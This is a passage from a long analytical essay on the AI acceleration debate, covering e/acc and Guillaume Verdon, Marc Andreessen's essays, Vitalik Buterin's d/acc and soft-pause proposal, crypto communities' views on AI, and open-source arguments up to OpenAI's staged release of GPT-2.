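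Bayeslord thought the label spread because the founders left it vague. They didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, and a short list of principles gave critics less to attack. It was also easy to join. LessWrong's moderators advised newcomers to learn the argument about AI before posting on it, while e/acc supporters only had to add "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, as Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, did. An informal poll that Asparouhova cites found supporters split roughly evenly between left and right. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), which comes from the older accelerationist scene, dismisses the newcomers as centrists, and Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat.

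Attention caused problems for the movement. In March 2023, the musician Grimes warned its founders that they were frightening people at non-profits into lobbying for regulation. That November, the press framed the struggle over OpenAI's leadership as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, according to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. By December, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was warning against "effective acceleration" by name.

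The same month Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a start-up building AI hardware. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had matched the two voices. Verdon then began giving interviews under his own name. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reports one in which he defended the influence of billionaires as "proof-of-stake voting", after the system that gives people who own more of a cryptocurrency more say in running it. He had also argued for spreading the ownership of computing power more widely, but he objected mainly to control by officials and safety researchers, and much less to private fortunes.

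### From physics to markets

The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of propositions that reduces to this chain:

- Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and dissipate it, and life spreads because it does this well.
- Intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies, states and economies are larger organisms that do the same, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
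- Nobody understands such a complex system well enough to run it from the top, and competition among many approaches adapts faster than central control.
- People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow, in machines as well as in bodies.

The physics is real but covers much less than the founders need. A theorem associated with the physicist Gavin Crooks compares a process with its exact reverse:

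P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(*Q* / *kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. A process that releases ten times *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and for something as large as an egg the ratio is so large that broken eggs never reassemble. But the theorem doesn't rank futures by how much heat each would produce. Jeremy England, the physicist whom the founders cite, proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can, in some conditions, settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. His proposal may help to explain how life began, but it is much weaker than the founders' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever captures and uses more energy.

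Living things also add little to the total energy dissipated, since a lifeless Earth would dissipate almost as much. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates nearly all of it away as heat, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts.

The claim that intelligence speeds growth is much easier to accept, since inventions account for most of the rise in living standards and AI now does some of the inventing. But it doesn't settle who would benefit from the growth, which is the main question for people worried about losing control of AI.

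The founders base their claim about competition on a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an economy grow by 2 per cent a year and the other half by 8 per cent. The fast firms take a larger share each year, so the average growth rate initially rises by about 0.09 percentage points a year. If every firm grew by 5 per cent, the average would never rise. Verdon concludes that regulation slows progress by making everybody do the same thing.

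"Fitness" in the theorem means only how fast something multiplies, so it applies to both better medicines and spam. The theorem also assumes that the failures die out while the rest carry on. Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a disaster. If a disaster ruins only the laboratory that caused it, variety helps because the others can learn from the failure. If any single disaster would kill everyone, the chance that everyone dies is about 63 per cent. Verdon granted in the diyhpl.us conversation that more variance means "more potential for downside", but he treated the downside as something civilisation survives.

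The founders have a better argument against central control itself. A single authority over AI is a single point of failure, because if corrupt people capture it, nobody is left to correct them. Bayeslord added that keeping powerful models on company servers leaves everyone else's defences weak, so a criminal has much to gain from building an equivalent in secret. If capabilities spread evenly, defences can improve along with them.

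Competition among AI systems works fairly well against tyranny and misuse, but less well against misaligned AI. Competing systems protect people only if some of them are on people's side, and systems that companies train by similar methods may fail in similar ways. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky supports the founders' position, but it depends on how AI develops, which can't be determined from thermodynamics.

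The weakest part of the argument is the step from what nature does to what people should do. One reader replied under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger organisms. The doctor's biology is correct, but nobody would accept it as a reason to withhold treatment. Defenders can't repair this step by saying that resistance is pointless, because inevitable growth wouldn't need a movement to help it, and if people can slow growth, they still have to decide whether they should. Supporters can drop the physics and say that growth cures poverty and disease, which most of them seem to believe.

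### Does e/acc accept human replacement?

Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative. The founders' text partly supports this charge. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They add that working directly on that transfer is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. However, they apply the "post-humanist" label only to parts of the movement, including Beff Jezos.

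Some accelerationists offer two reassurances about AI replacing humans. The first is that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out because conscious ones have an evolutionary advantage. These accelerationists give no evidence for this, and a market would favour an unconscious system that did the same work more cheaply. The second is that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree. That is true, but most of those species are extinct, so it offers humans little comfort.

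The founders can want machine intelligence without wanting people to die, because a new branch need not destroy the old one. But their theory makes human extinction hard to rule out. If competition rewards whoever captures energy best, and machines become better at it than people, nothing in the theory ensures that people get a share. Protecting people would require restraining the competition, which the founders oppose.

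Bayeslord rejected the idea that e/acc opposes alignment work, calling "reliability engineering" valuable while adding that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" should lose. Asparouhova reports that both founders have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare and object only to using fear as the main guide. This rebuts the charge that e/acc rejects alignment outright. But reliability engineering usually means finding a product's failures and fixing them, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano worry about a failure that would leave no chance to fix anything afterward. Verdon also told AI companies to "stop neutering your models", so his support for alignment did not extend to many of the restrictions companies were putting on their models in its name.

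### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave the movement a much larger audience. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* on a16z's website in June 2023 because, as Shin (2023) reports in Fortune, he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In it, he promised every child a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and called spreading AI a moral obligation.

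He then sorted the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms from American Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers supported the ban because they sold illegal drink. In the AI debate, he argued, sincere believers provide cover for chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. He also counted people with paid jobs in AI safety as probable bootleggers. The same suspicion of self-interest applies to him, because his firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain from light regulation.

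Andreessen dismissed four of the five dangers he discussed: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. The essay ends with the danger he took most seriously, that China will win the race to build AI.

On extinction, Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. This is a response to stories about machines that wake up and hate people, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system choose actions that serve some objective. Chess programs have done that for decades without being alive. Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had. That was a fair question in 2023, though his own forecast of a near-utopia was no easier to test.

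The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay critically, pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when he lists its benefits but as merely code when he discusses its dangers. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still complained that Andreessen had answered the question by calling people cultists. Some of Andreessen's allies also disagreed with him about control. Andreessen insisted that people own and control AI, but three months earlier Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, had told him and the founders of e/acc that neural networks work because they are "untamable".

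In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which consists mostly of short paragraphs beginning "We believe". He argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that technology must supply it because the other two have limits. He wants energy use per person to rise to a thousand times rich-world levels and expects the planet to support 50 billion people. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. His "patron saints" include Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and Nick Land.

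Land is an odd choice for Andreessen. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but writes that the machine "works for us", although he had explained in the March 2023 conversation that, in Land's view, people may be its slaves. The manifesto is therefore closer to ordinary free-market economics than to Land's or Verdon's ideas, and in it Andreessen does not welcome a successor to humanity.

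The harshest line in Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths that a slowed-down AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Delay may well lead to deaths, but deaths from extinction count too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a one-year delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Someone as sure as Andreessen that the risk is zero should oppose the delay, as should anyone who thinks waiting a year would not reduce the risk. The manifesto gives no reasons for either belief.

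Meyer (2023) argued that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" was both political and utopian, though Andreessen denied it was either. Fortune (2023) quoted the AI researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who called himself a techno-optimist too but saw no need to ignore risks. The columnist Ezra Klein thought the contempt in such writing would turn people against growth, and called the outlook "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice".

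### A reaction to the backlash

Asparouhova argues that the label appealed to technologists outside AI because the public had turned against technology companies in the 2010s. Founders had grown used to admiration. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, politicians and journalists blamed social media for the result, as well as for loneliness and political strife. Many technologists were ashamed of their industry and looked for a better account of its purpose.

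Some technologists campaigned against the harms of social media. Others turned to right-wing politics, to the study of how progress happens, or to fixing San Francisco. Then in 2023 prominent AI researchers and executives signed public warnings about their own work. Asparouhova thinks this was unusual, because technologists have normally defended an invention while outsiders worried about it. Verdon's account of his own motives fits this view. He said that engineers in large companies had learned to hate themselves, and that he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

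The explanation is persuasive about the mood, but it has two gaps. The founders launched e/acc a year before the public warnings, so the warnings can explain its growth but not its origin. The backlash drove some people towards tech ethics and others towards acceleration, so something else must explain which way they went. Technologists have also worried about their own inventions before. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some of their own gene-splicing experiments before anyone had been harmed.

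Older loyalties and money probably helped determine which side people took. One sympathiser, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, recognised in e/acc all the subjects that the Extropian mailing lists used to discuss, along with their libertarian politics. The critic Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both effective altruism and e/acc thinly cover the technology industry's usual impulses with philosophy. That describes investors better than the handful of anonymous engineers talking at four in the morning, who had little to gain from e/acc at first.

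### After the 2024 election

Several technology executives greeted Trump's victory in November 2024 in accelerationist terms. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name, and Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, looked forward to less red tape. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. It is hard to say how much of this the movement caused, because investors wanted lighter regulation long before it began.

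The alliance later soured for some. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies "decel", the movement's insult for people who want to slow technology down, to Trump himself. The administration stayed close to Andreessen on at least one question, since its objection to a slowdown in 2026 also rested on China.

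## Why did cryptocurrency communities divide over AI?

Cryptocurrency money went to both sides of the argument over acceleration. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests heavily in blockchain start-ups and wanted governments to leave AI alone. Bankman-Fried paid for work on AI catastrophe until his exchange, FTX, failed. Buterin gave a fortune to a group that campaigns for strict rules on AI, and later wrote the best-known attempt to reconcile the two sides. All three were involved in a field founded on the idea that nobody should have to trust a central authority, and that idea can lead people to either side of the AI debate.

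### What cryptocurrency inherited

The idea that people should have software governments cannot control is older than Bitcoin. In 1992, programmers in the San Francisco area started the cypherpunks mailing list, and several of its members also wrote on the Extropians' list. They wanted everyone to have encryption that no government could break. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that governments and companies would not grant privacy out of kindness, so people had to write the software themselves. At the time, the US government restricted the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave officials a way to listen, and warned that criminals and terrorists would otherwise be able to hide. Few people bought the chip, and by 2000 the government had loosened most of its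 export rules.

Bitcoin, which started in 2009, applied the same approach to money. Thousands of computers hold copies of one ledger, so no bank can block a payment or quietly alter a balance. Ethereum extended the approach in 2015 to programs, which anyone can publish without permission. Buterin still sees this as its purpose. In a New Year's message that Roberts (2026) reported, he called on Ethereum to fulfil its original mission as a "world computer" for a freer and more open internet.

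People with these commitments can easily come to dislike AI regulation. A licence to train a large model would require permission from the kind of authority that blockchain developers try to do without. Model weights, like encryption software, can be copied as files, and official warnings about what criminals might do with them resemble the warnings about encryption in the 1990s. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a capable model can help its user break into a computer as well as secure one.

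The same commitments can lead people to see AI itself as the enemy. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and AI makes it cheap for a state to watch everybody. Peter Thiel, an investor whose fellowship programme had paid Buterin to leave university, said in 2018 that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". Chris Dixon, who runs a16z's cryptocurrency funds, makes a more hopeful argument in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025). He thinks blockchains can move economic power from the big platforms back to the edges of the network.

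The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can be decentralised. If open models running on scattered hardware can keep up with those of the leading companies, more AI spreads power and regulation hinders that. But if the largest computing cluster always produces the best models, faster progress centralises power faster, and a consistent cypherpunk has a reason to want a slowdown.

Neither position requires a machine with aims of its own. Some cryptocurrency enthusiasts encountered the worry about such machines in February 2023, when the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, interviewed Yudkowsky. The hosts had planned to discuss how AI and cryptocurrency might fit together, but they released the conversation under the title "We're All Gonna Die".

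### Why Buterin thinks AI is different

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023 in reply to Andreessen's manifesto of the month before. Like Andreessen, he says he is very uneasy about slowing technology down, and he notes that life expectancy rose so much in the twentieth century that both world wars appear on the chart as brief dips. But he denies that progress corrects its own mistakes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after people worried about the climate funded decades of research. In his view, the profit motive alone would not have produced either result.

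Buterin then rejects the claim that AI is "just another technology", like the printing press or the telephone. People who feared those inventions nearly always turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to discount new alarms. But Buterin argues that AI belongs in a different and much smaller class, so those earlier mistakes are poor evidence about it. He describes AI as a new type of mind that may overtake people's mental abilities, and compares its arrival with humans surpassing monkeys or multicellular life surpassing single cells.

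Vitalik Buterin mostly follows the rationalists on extinction. He relies on instrumental convergence, and adds that some civilisation would survive a pandemic or a nuclear war, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors even on Mars. He is less certain than Yudkowsky and calls the scenario speculative. He still thinks it deserves at least a little worry, because the arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny. That scrutiny is weaker support than it sounds, since for most of the decade nobody could run an experiment that might have refuted the arguments.

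Buterin also worries about friendly superintelligence. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent machines they would like to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which vast AIs called Minds look after everyone. Buterin objects that the Minds make all the important decisions and the people are in effect their pets. He doesn't expect humans to stay in charge of smarter machines either. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and whether they could talk the child into signing their release. The comparison helps show how weak formal authority is against superior intelligence, but it assumes that the machine wants to be free, which people like Andreessen dispute.

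Buterin's third fear comes from cypherpunk politics. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot cannot reach everywhere. Modern transport removed the limit of distance, and Buterin thinks AI could remove the other limit, the ruler's attention. If OpenAI can serve more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might be able to run a country the same way. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders but robots would not, so a regime with good enough surveillance might never fall.

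This last argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it can persuade readers who think the extinction argument is science fiction. It also explains why Buterin couldn't simply join those who wanted an international authority to control AI.

### Defence first

He called his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" comes from effective altruist writing on "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A technology favours offence if it makes harming others easier, and defence if it makes protection easier. Ideally, that protection doesn't rely on a large central power.

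Buterin thinks the balance between offence and defence affects politics as well as safety. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it govern itself, while the open Eurasian steppe favoured conquerors. Medieval castles complicate this view because they were excellent defences but let local lords dominate everyone nearby. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) specified that he wanted defence of the Swiss kind, not lords and castles. So defence alone is not enough for him, and it must also decentralise power.

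He sorts defensive technology by what it protects:

| Kind of defence | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, failed supply chains | Satellite internet in Ukraine, local production of essentials |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Cleaner indoor air, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber, where people agree who the attacker is | Hacking, theft, surveillance | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, blockchains |
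| Information, where they may not agree | Scams, falsehoods | Community Notes on X, prediction markets |

He favours cryptographic tools such as the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a person prove a fact without revealing anything else. Someone could use one to show a website that they are a unique citizen of a country without disclosing which citizen. The site could then keep out bots without anyone having to build a central register of its users.

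An experiment among Ethereum users helps explain Buterin's preference for defence over policing. Gitcoin Grants funds public projects by matching donations, with a formula that rewards having many donors. After a quarrel about payments to Twitter personalities, Buterin proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the change. He concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding. Defence leaves such groups with fewer disputes to judge, because people can protect themselves.

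Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money the Bitcoin paper cites, sympathised with d/acc but feared that AI might by its nature work against the movement's aims. He argued that training a system to manipulate a person is a fairly simple optimisation problem, because the person either complies or doesn't, whereas helping someone resist manipulation requires knowing which influences are good for them. He also expected AI to centralise the economy. Large firms waste effort getting employees with different aims to cooperate. Copies of one AI would have much less trouble cooperating, so a single system could profitably run far more of the economy.

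Another objection is that a fix could come too late. Buterin observes that one version of civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. Smog, for example, killed people for decades while others worked on it. But rationalists fear a first failure that kills everyone, which no later version could repair.

### What the polls asked

Buterin conceded that air filters and better encryption do not solve the problem of superintelligence. Many people worried about superintelligence propose that one trusted international body build or control it on everybody's behalf. Buterin doubted that the public would trust any such body, so he ran polls on three platforms. He asked whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by a single group with a ten-year head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. The single group was a corporation, a government or a multinational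 body, depending on the poll. The delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

The polls reached people who follow Buterin, so they are weak evidence about the public, or even about cryptocurrency users in general. He acknowledged that each poll was small but thought the uniform result made up for it. It does so only partly, because all nine polls reached much the same audience and so share a bias that more such polls would not remove.

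The wording matters more, because Buterin presented the choice as one about a technology too dangerous to release for anyone to use. People who wanted AI to be open to all had no answer to pick, so some votes for delay may have come from people who opposed monopoly but would have rejected a delay if openness had been an option. Buterin also left out of the question that some body would have to enforce a ten-year ban everywhere, and that this body would itself hold considerable central power. He makes a similar point elsewhere in the essay, when he writes that only a world government could find and stop every small group experimenting on its own hardware.

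Regulators who propose to license a few trusted companies can't assume that people who fear AI will support them. Buterin wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced research, combined with compulsory open source for all less advanced work, might be more popular than licensing.

Buterin was no happier with the opposite plan, which Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the exchange Coinbase, had promoted as "polytheistic AI". Many groups would build many AIs, and none would become strong enough to rule the rest. Buterin had seen at Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. A program called Prysm once ran more than 70 per cent of the computers that keep the network in agreement, and a fault in it could have disrupted the whole system. Its share fell below 45 per cent only because people campaigned for alternatives. Buterin thought superintelligent systems that improve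 themselves would be harder to keep in balance, and that humans might still end up as their pets.

The remaining option was to merge with the machines. Buterin wanted tools that keep a person involved at each step, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually human minds running on computers. This is the weakest part of the essay because surgical devices need years of trials, while software can improve in months. Merging would therefore probably require the same delay in AI development that he thought would be so hard to enforce.

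### An accidental fortune

Buterin had already funded a good deal of AI safety work by the time he wrote the essay. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke currency with a dog mascot, sent him an enormous number of their coins without asking, largely for publicity. He destroyed about four fifths of the coins so that nobody could sell them, and gave away most of the rest. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that he transferred more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion, to a Covid relief fund for India.

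Another part went to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. InfluenceWatch puts this gift at $665.8 million. Such values are the number of coins multiplied by their price, and the price of a joke currency can fall sharply once a large holder starts to sell. Even so, the money transformed a small organisation. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, counted about two dozen employees at the institute, which was building a network to press governments for strict rules on AI. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page, so the full nominal gift would cover more than fourteen years at that rate.

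The institute says that Buterin is its largest donor by far, that his gift was unconditional, and that he has no role in its decisions. The donation is therefore good evidence that he took AI risk seriously in 2021, but it shows little about which policies he wanted. Two and a half years later, he criticised licensing schemes and other plans that rely on a few powerful people.

### Praise from both sides

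Before publishing the essay, Buterin showed it to people who disagreed with one another. He thanks Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at a16z; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Fortune (2020) describes Tallinn as a founder of the Future of Life Institute and a donor to Soares's institute.

The cryptocurrency press welcomed Buterin's essay, partly because it reflected well on the industry. Unchained contrasted him with Bankman-Fried and other discredited cryptocurrency celebrities, and placed the essay between the effective altruists and the accelerationists after the dispute over OpenAI's leadership. Fortune (2023) compared him favourably with Andreessen and Srinivasan. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, said it was very rare to win praise, as he had, both from people who wanted to speed AI up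 and from people who feared it. They discussed trust in authority as a hidden source of disagreement about AI, which is easy to see in cryptocurrency communities because so many of their members distrust authority.

The essay probably won some of its support by covering so much. Buterin told accelerationists that d/acc was a subspecies of e/acc, and gave libertarians, public-health campaigners and blockchain advocates their own reasons to join. Readers could approve of better vaccines and ignore the passages about banning research. One puzzled reader asked how people could unite behind a 10,000-word manifesto, and invited others to summarise it in a paragraph without looking at anyone else's attempt.

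Still, d/acc gained an organised following. In November 2024 it had its own day at Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference. Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, joined Buterin and the economist Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

### From the soft pause to the debate with Verdon

Buterin's restatement in January 2025 was tougher about AI. According to a summary by ChainCatcher (2025), he proposed that users, deployers and developers of AI bear legal liability for harm. He wanted governments to be able to impose a "soft pause" only if liability proved too weak. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

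Vitalik Buterin designed his proposed pause on AI computing for people who distrust whoever would control it. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them working unless they receive new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's machines and leave a friend's running. This limits favouritism much better than a licensing office would, though three bodies would still hold a veto over a large part of the world economy. The pause also depends on very few companies being able to make the chips, a concentration that cypherpunks dislike.

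In March 2026, Buterin and Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, debated whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether a slowdown is realistic and who benefits from open source on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he did not oppose AGI but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

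Even if AGI would prevent every death, a four-year delay would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than three percentage points, which is four times the threshold for a one-year delay. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent would need the delay to remove almost a third of it. By the same calculation, a four-hundred-year delay could never be worth it, because everyone now alive would die before it ended.

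Verdon's side has a good objection to d/acc, which is that blockchains can coordinate people and record their decisions but do not make chips. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a commentary on the debate, points out that leading models need tens of thousands of specialised processors, which a few companies design, manufacture and own. It adds that many blockchain projects give votes in proportion to holdings, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the system meant to restrain it. Buterin had seen a similar problem in an Ethereum voting tool that a few wealthy holders dominated.

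The hardware objection also applies to Verdon's argument. He expects open competition to spread power, but competition for scarce and expensive chips may concentrate it.

By May 2026 Buterin was putting more weight on human agency. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the danger of relying too much on AI, as well as "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

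### Who stood to gain

The debate's setting showed how closely the two industries' investors overlap. a16z has large funds for cryptocurrency and for AI, and in December 2023 it led an investment in Mistral, a French maker of open-weight models. The moderator, Eddy Lazzarin, is chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm. The firm's page for *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), its repost of the debate, also lists *The Case Against an AI Pause*, in which Lazzarin takes part. Such a firm gains from fast progress and light regulation in both fields, and would lose from a 90 per cent cut in computing power.

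Other people sold tokens tied to AI. Bittensor pays people in its own token for contributing to a shared network of AI models, and Akash and Render run markets where people rent out graphics chips. In 2024, three older projects agreed to merge their tokens under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that they can prove they are not bots, a service that becomes more useful as AI improves. The price of Worldcoin's token jumped in February 2024 after OpenAI showed a new, unrelated video generator.

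People who own AI tokens benefit when the public is excited about AI and nervous about who controls it. That should encourage them to see OpenAI as a threat and a pause as a mistake. Buterin stands to benefit too, because a world that fears central control has more use for Ethereum, and he recommended d/acc to blockchain advocates as a more modern story than the one about hyperinflation and banks. But self-interest does not easily explain his soft pause, which would shut down much of the hardware that AI tokens depend on. Tokens also cannot explain the original distrust of authority, which the cypherpunks held long before there was anything to sell. Money probably had more influence on which arguments spread than on that distrust.

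### The users nobody asked

It is unknown how far any of this describes ordinary cryptocurrency users. Buterin, Thiel, Srinivasan and Dixon are rich men with large audiences, and they disagree with one another. Cryptocurrency communities have no equivalent of the LessWrong or effective altruism surveys, and Buterin's nine polls come closest.

In Pew Research Center surveys, about one in six American adults say they have invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency. Many of them presumably bought some coins through an app and have never heard of the cypherpunks. Posts on Crypto Twitter are a poor guide to their views on AI, because automated accounts and paid promoters are common there and owners of AI tokens have a reason to sound enthusiastic. Token prices are no better, since a buyer may simply expect to resell to someone more excited.

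A useful survey would ask a random sample of the public about cryptocurrency and AI, then compare cryptocurrency owners with non-owners of the same age and sex. Owners are disproportionately young men, who may see AI differently for reasons unrelated to cryptocurrency.

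## Why did open-source developers treat concentrated control as the greater danger?

Open-source developers had rules about who should control software long before they had to decide who should control AI. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the free-software movement in 1983 because companies had begun to stop customers from reading and changing the programs they used. He wanted everyone to be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, modify it and pass it on. In 1998 the new Open Source Initiative adopted a similar rule that a licence may not forbid people to use the code in a particular line of work. Asparouhova recalls in The New Atlantis that developers of that period also insisted that nobody should hold them liable for what users did.

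Open-source developers remembered the 1990s fight over exporting encryption as a victory. When Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, US prosecutors investigated him for three years. MIT's university press printed the source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In 1996 a federal judge agreed that source code is a form of speech. Strong encryption did shield some criminals, as officials had warned, but it also came to protect ordinary online shopping and banking, and many developers learned to distrust such warnings.

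### OpenAI's promise and its second thoughts

OpenAI at first seemed to agree with open-source developers. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman told Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but that everyone would be able to use it, instead of only Google. When Levy asked whether this would also help a villain like Dr Evil, Altman replied that most people are good, so many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a villain who had the only AI.

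Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gave a rationalist's answer six days after the announcement. He replaced Dr Evil with a race between Dr Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr Amoral works faster, so Dr Good can win only with a large lead, which she gives up by publishing her methods. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person set the pace. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many groups would then have roughly equal systems. But he thought a sudden jump to superhuman AI was more likely, and that nobody would really "have" an AI after that.

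He took the concentration of power much less seriously. He pointed out that governments had threatened to break up Microsoft and said they would treat an AI monopolist the same way, unless its system became too strong for them to react, which would again require a sudden jump in capability. This argument works better for companies than for governments. No higher authority can restrain a state that uses AI to control its own citizens, and developers who had fought the export rules distrusted states at least as much as companies.

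Safety researchers also disagreed, as Krakovna (2016) described in *Clopen AI*. She thought many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few create AGI and choose its values. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term but found the later effects hard to judge. He thought they might depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to give future generations equal weight.

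OpenAI's leaders moved towards Alexander's view almost at once. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the founders had promised openness, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, responded to the essay in an email to Musk and others. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the result, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Outsiders learned of this when OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

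### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion.

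The debate over OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was heated. EFF left open whether the decision was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published both a plea to release the model and a defence of OpenAI, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the blog of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, though its writer did not claim to know the right answer.

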